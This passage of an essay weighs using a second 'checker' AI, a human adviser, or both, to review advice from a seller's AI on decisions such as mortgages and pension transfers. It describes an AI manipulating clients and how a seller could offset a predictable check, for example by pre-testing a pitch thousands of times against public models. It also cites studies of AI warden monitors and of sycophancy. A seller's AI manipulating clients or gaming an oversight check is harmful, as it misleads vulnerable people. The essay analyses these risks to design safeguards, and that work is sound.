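Whoever writes the second AI's instructions can turn it into an advocate, as Michigan's legislature did with its abortion documents. Publishing the instructions would let outsiders look for bias, but it would also help sellers predict the advice. A model may also keep its habits despite its instructions. When *Recognition Without Authorization* told models to answer like members of the Reddit community, they hedged less but became even more validating.

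A seller can prepare for a check that he can predict. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, modelled an adviser who knows what a client's own AI will say. Suppose a seller wants a buyer to value a house at £340,000 and knows that the buyer's AI will say £300,000. If the buyer averages the two figures, the seller can say £380,000 to reach his target. If the buyer consults the AI only sometimes, no single figure leads to £340,000 both with and without the AI's advice. In this model, a check that always happens is therefore easier to offset than one that might happen.

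The model does not allow for the possibility that a real buyer might distrust a figure as high as £380,000. But a seller's AI could test its pitch thousands of times on any publicly available AI model. Assigning the checker at random would make this harder, though it would help less if the approved AI models share the same weaknesses.

The second AI should probably read the first conversation, but only after recording a provisional view. It cannot correct a seller's false claims without reading them, and the client may not remember them all if there are dozens. But *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that AIs without a settled view are easy to persuade. Three AI persuaders of differing ability changed the answers of initially neutral models in 77 to 84 percent of conversations. The persuader's ability mattered about twice as much when the other model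 already held a position.

Adviser shopping would also take almost no effort, because a client who dislikes the answer could open a new conversation and describe her situation more favourably. The gatekeeper would need a record of every consultation, including the facts the client gave each time.

### The arguments for and against a second AI

A conversation with a second AI can cost pennies and take place the night before the signing. The second AI also does not depend on banks or brokers for its next client, unless its owner does. It may be the only adviser able to check all the claims a seller's AI makes while the client waits.

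The main objection is that a checker weaker than the seller's AI may itself be persuaded by the sales pitch, while a stronger one is another powerful persuader, and the client cannot tell whether it is right. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models, and models that reason before answering, were harder to persuade, which supports the first concern.

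The best reply comes from *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), in which a second AI read a conversation and privately warned the person being manipulated. The warnings roughly halved the manipulator's success in a trial with 120 people. In simulations where AIs played every part, the manipulator succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a checker, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as itself, so even the weak checker provided most of the benefit.

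In these simulations, the manipulator never exchanged messages with the checker, so the results do not show how a weak checker would cope with a seller's AI that tried to persuade it. The checker also raised false alarms, which lowered honest AIs' success rate by 14.8 percentage points.

The danger of a strong checker is harder to test, but a law could limit it by restricting what the checker does. It could list false claims, missing facts and alternatives, and say what would change its assessment, without arguing at length for a decision. It would then be less able to help someone who understands the facts but still feels unable to refuse.

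Relying on a few models also risks repeating the same mistake across many people. The British Steel advisers worked for hundreds of firms, and some gave good advice. If one AI had advised all the steelworkers, a single flaw could have affected everyone in the same position. Using several models would help less than it seems. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. With random rankings, almost everyone would have got one. Someone with an unusual but sound reason for a pension transfer could likewise find that no approved AI supports it.

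### A human adviser who uses AI

A human adviser can be useful without being cleverer than the seller's AI. A solicitor can call the bank, see the client alone and notice that she is frightened. The client can also sue a negligent solicitor, whereas a law on AI advisers would have to specify which company is liable. But solicitors are slow and expensive, and they may know less about the product than the AI they are supposed to check.

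| | Human adviser | AI adviser | Human using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check dozens of claims | An hour or more | Seconds | Minutes |
| Errors shared with the seller's AI | Probably fewer | Probably more | Depends on how far the human defers to the AI |
| Noticing pressure from a partner | Possible in a private meeting | Limited to what the client writes or says | Possible in a private meeting |
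| Risk of advising too many clients at once | High when many face a deadline | Low | Moderate |

For a decision as serious as mortgaging a home, combining a human adviser with an AI seems best, provided the human does some of the work first. The solicitor could meet the client, get the figures from the bank and write down a view, then use an AI to check the seller's claims and look for anything he missed. If he starts with the AI's answer, he may anchor on it, and the client will then pay a solicitor's fee for an AI's opinion. The British Steel advisers' use of templates shows how likely this is when clients are queuing.

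Relying on an AI alone is easier to defend when the alternative is no advice. If someone's pension is too small to justify the fee for full advice, a cheap check that catches some mistakes may be better than none. But a trustee who accepted that check as a substitute would need to know how often it was wrong.
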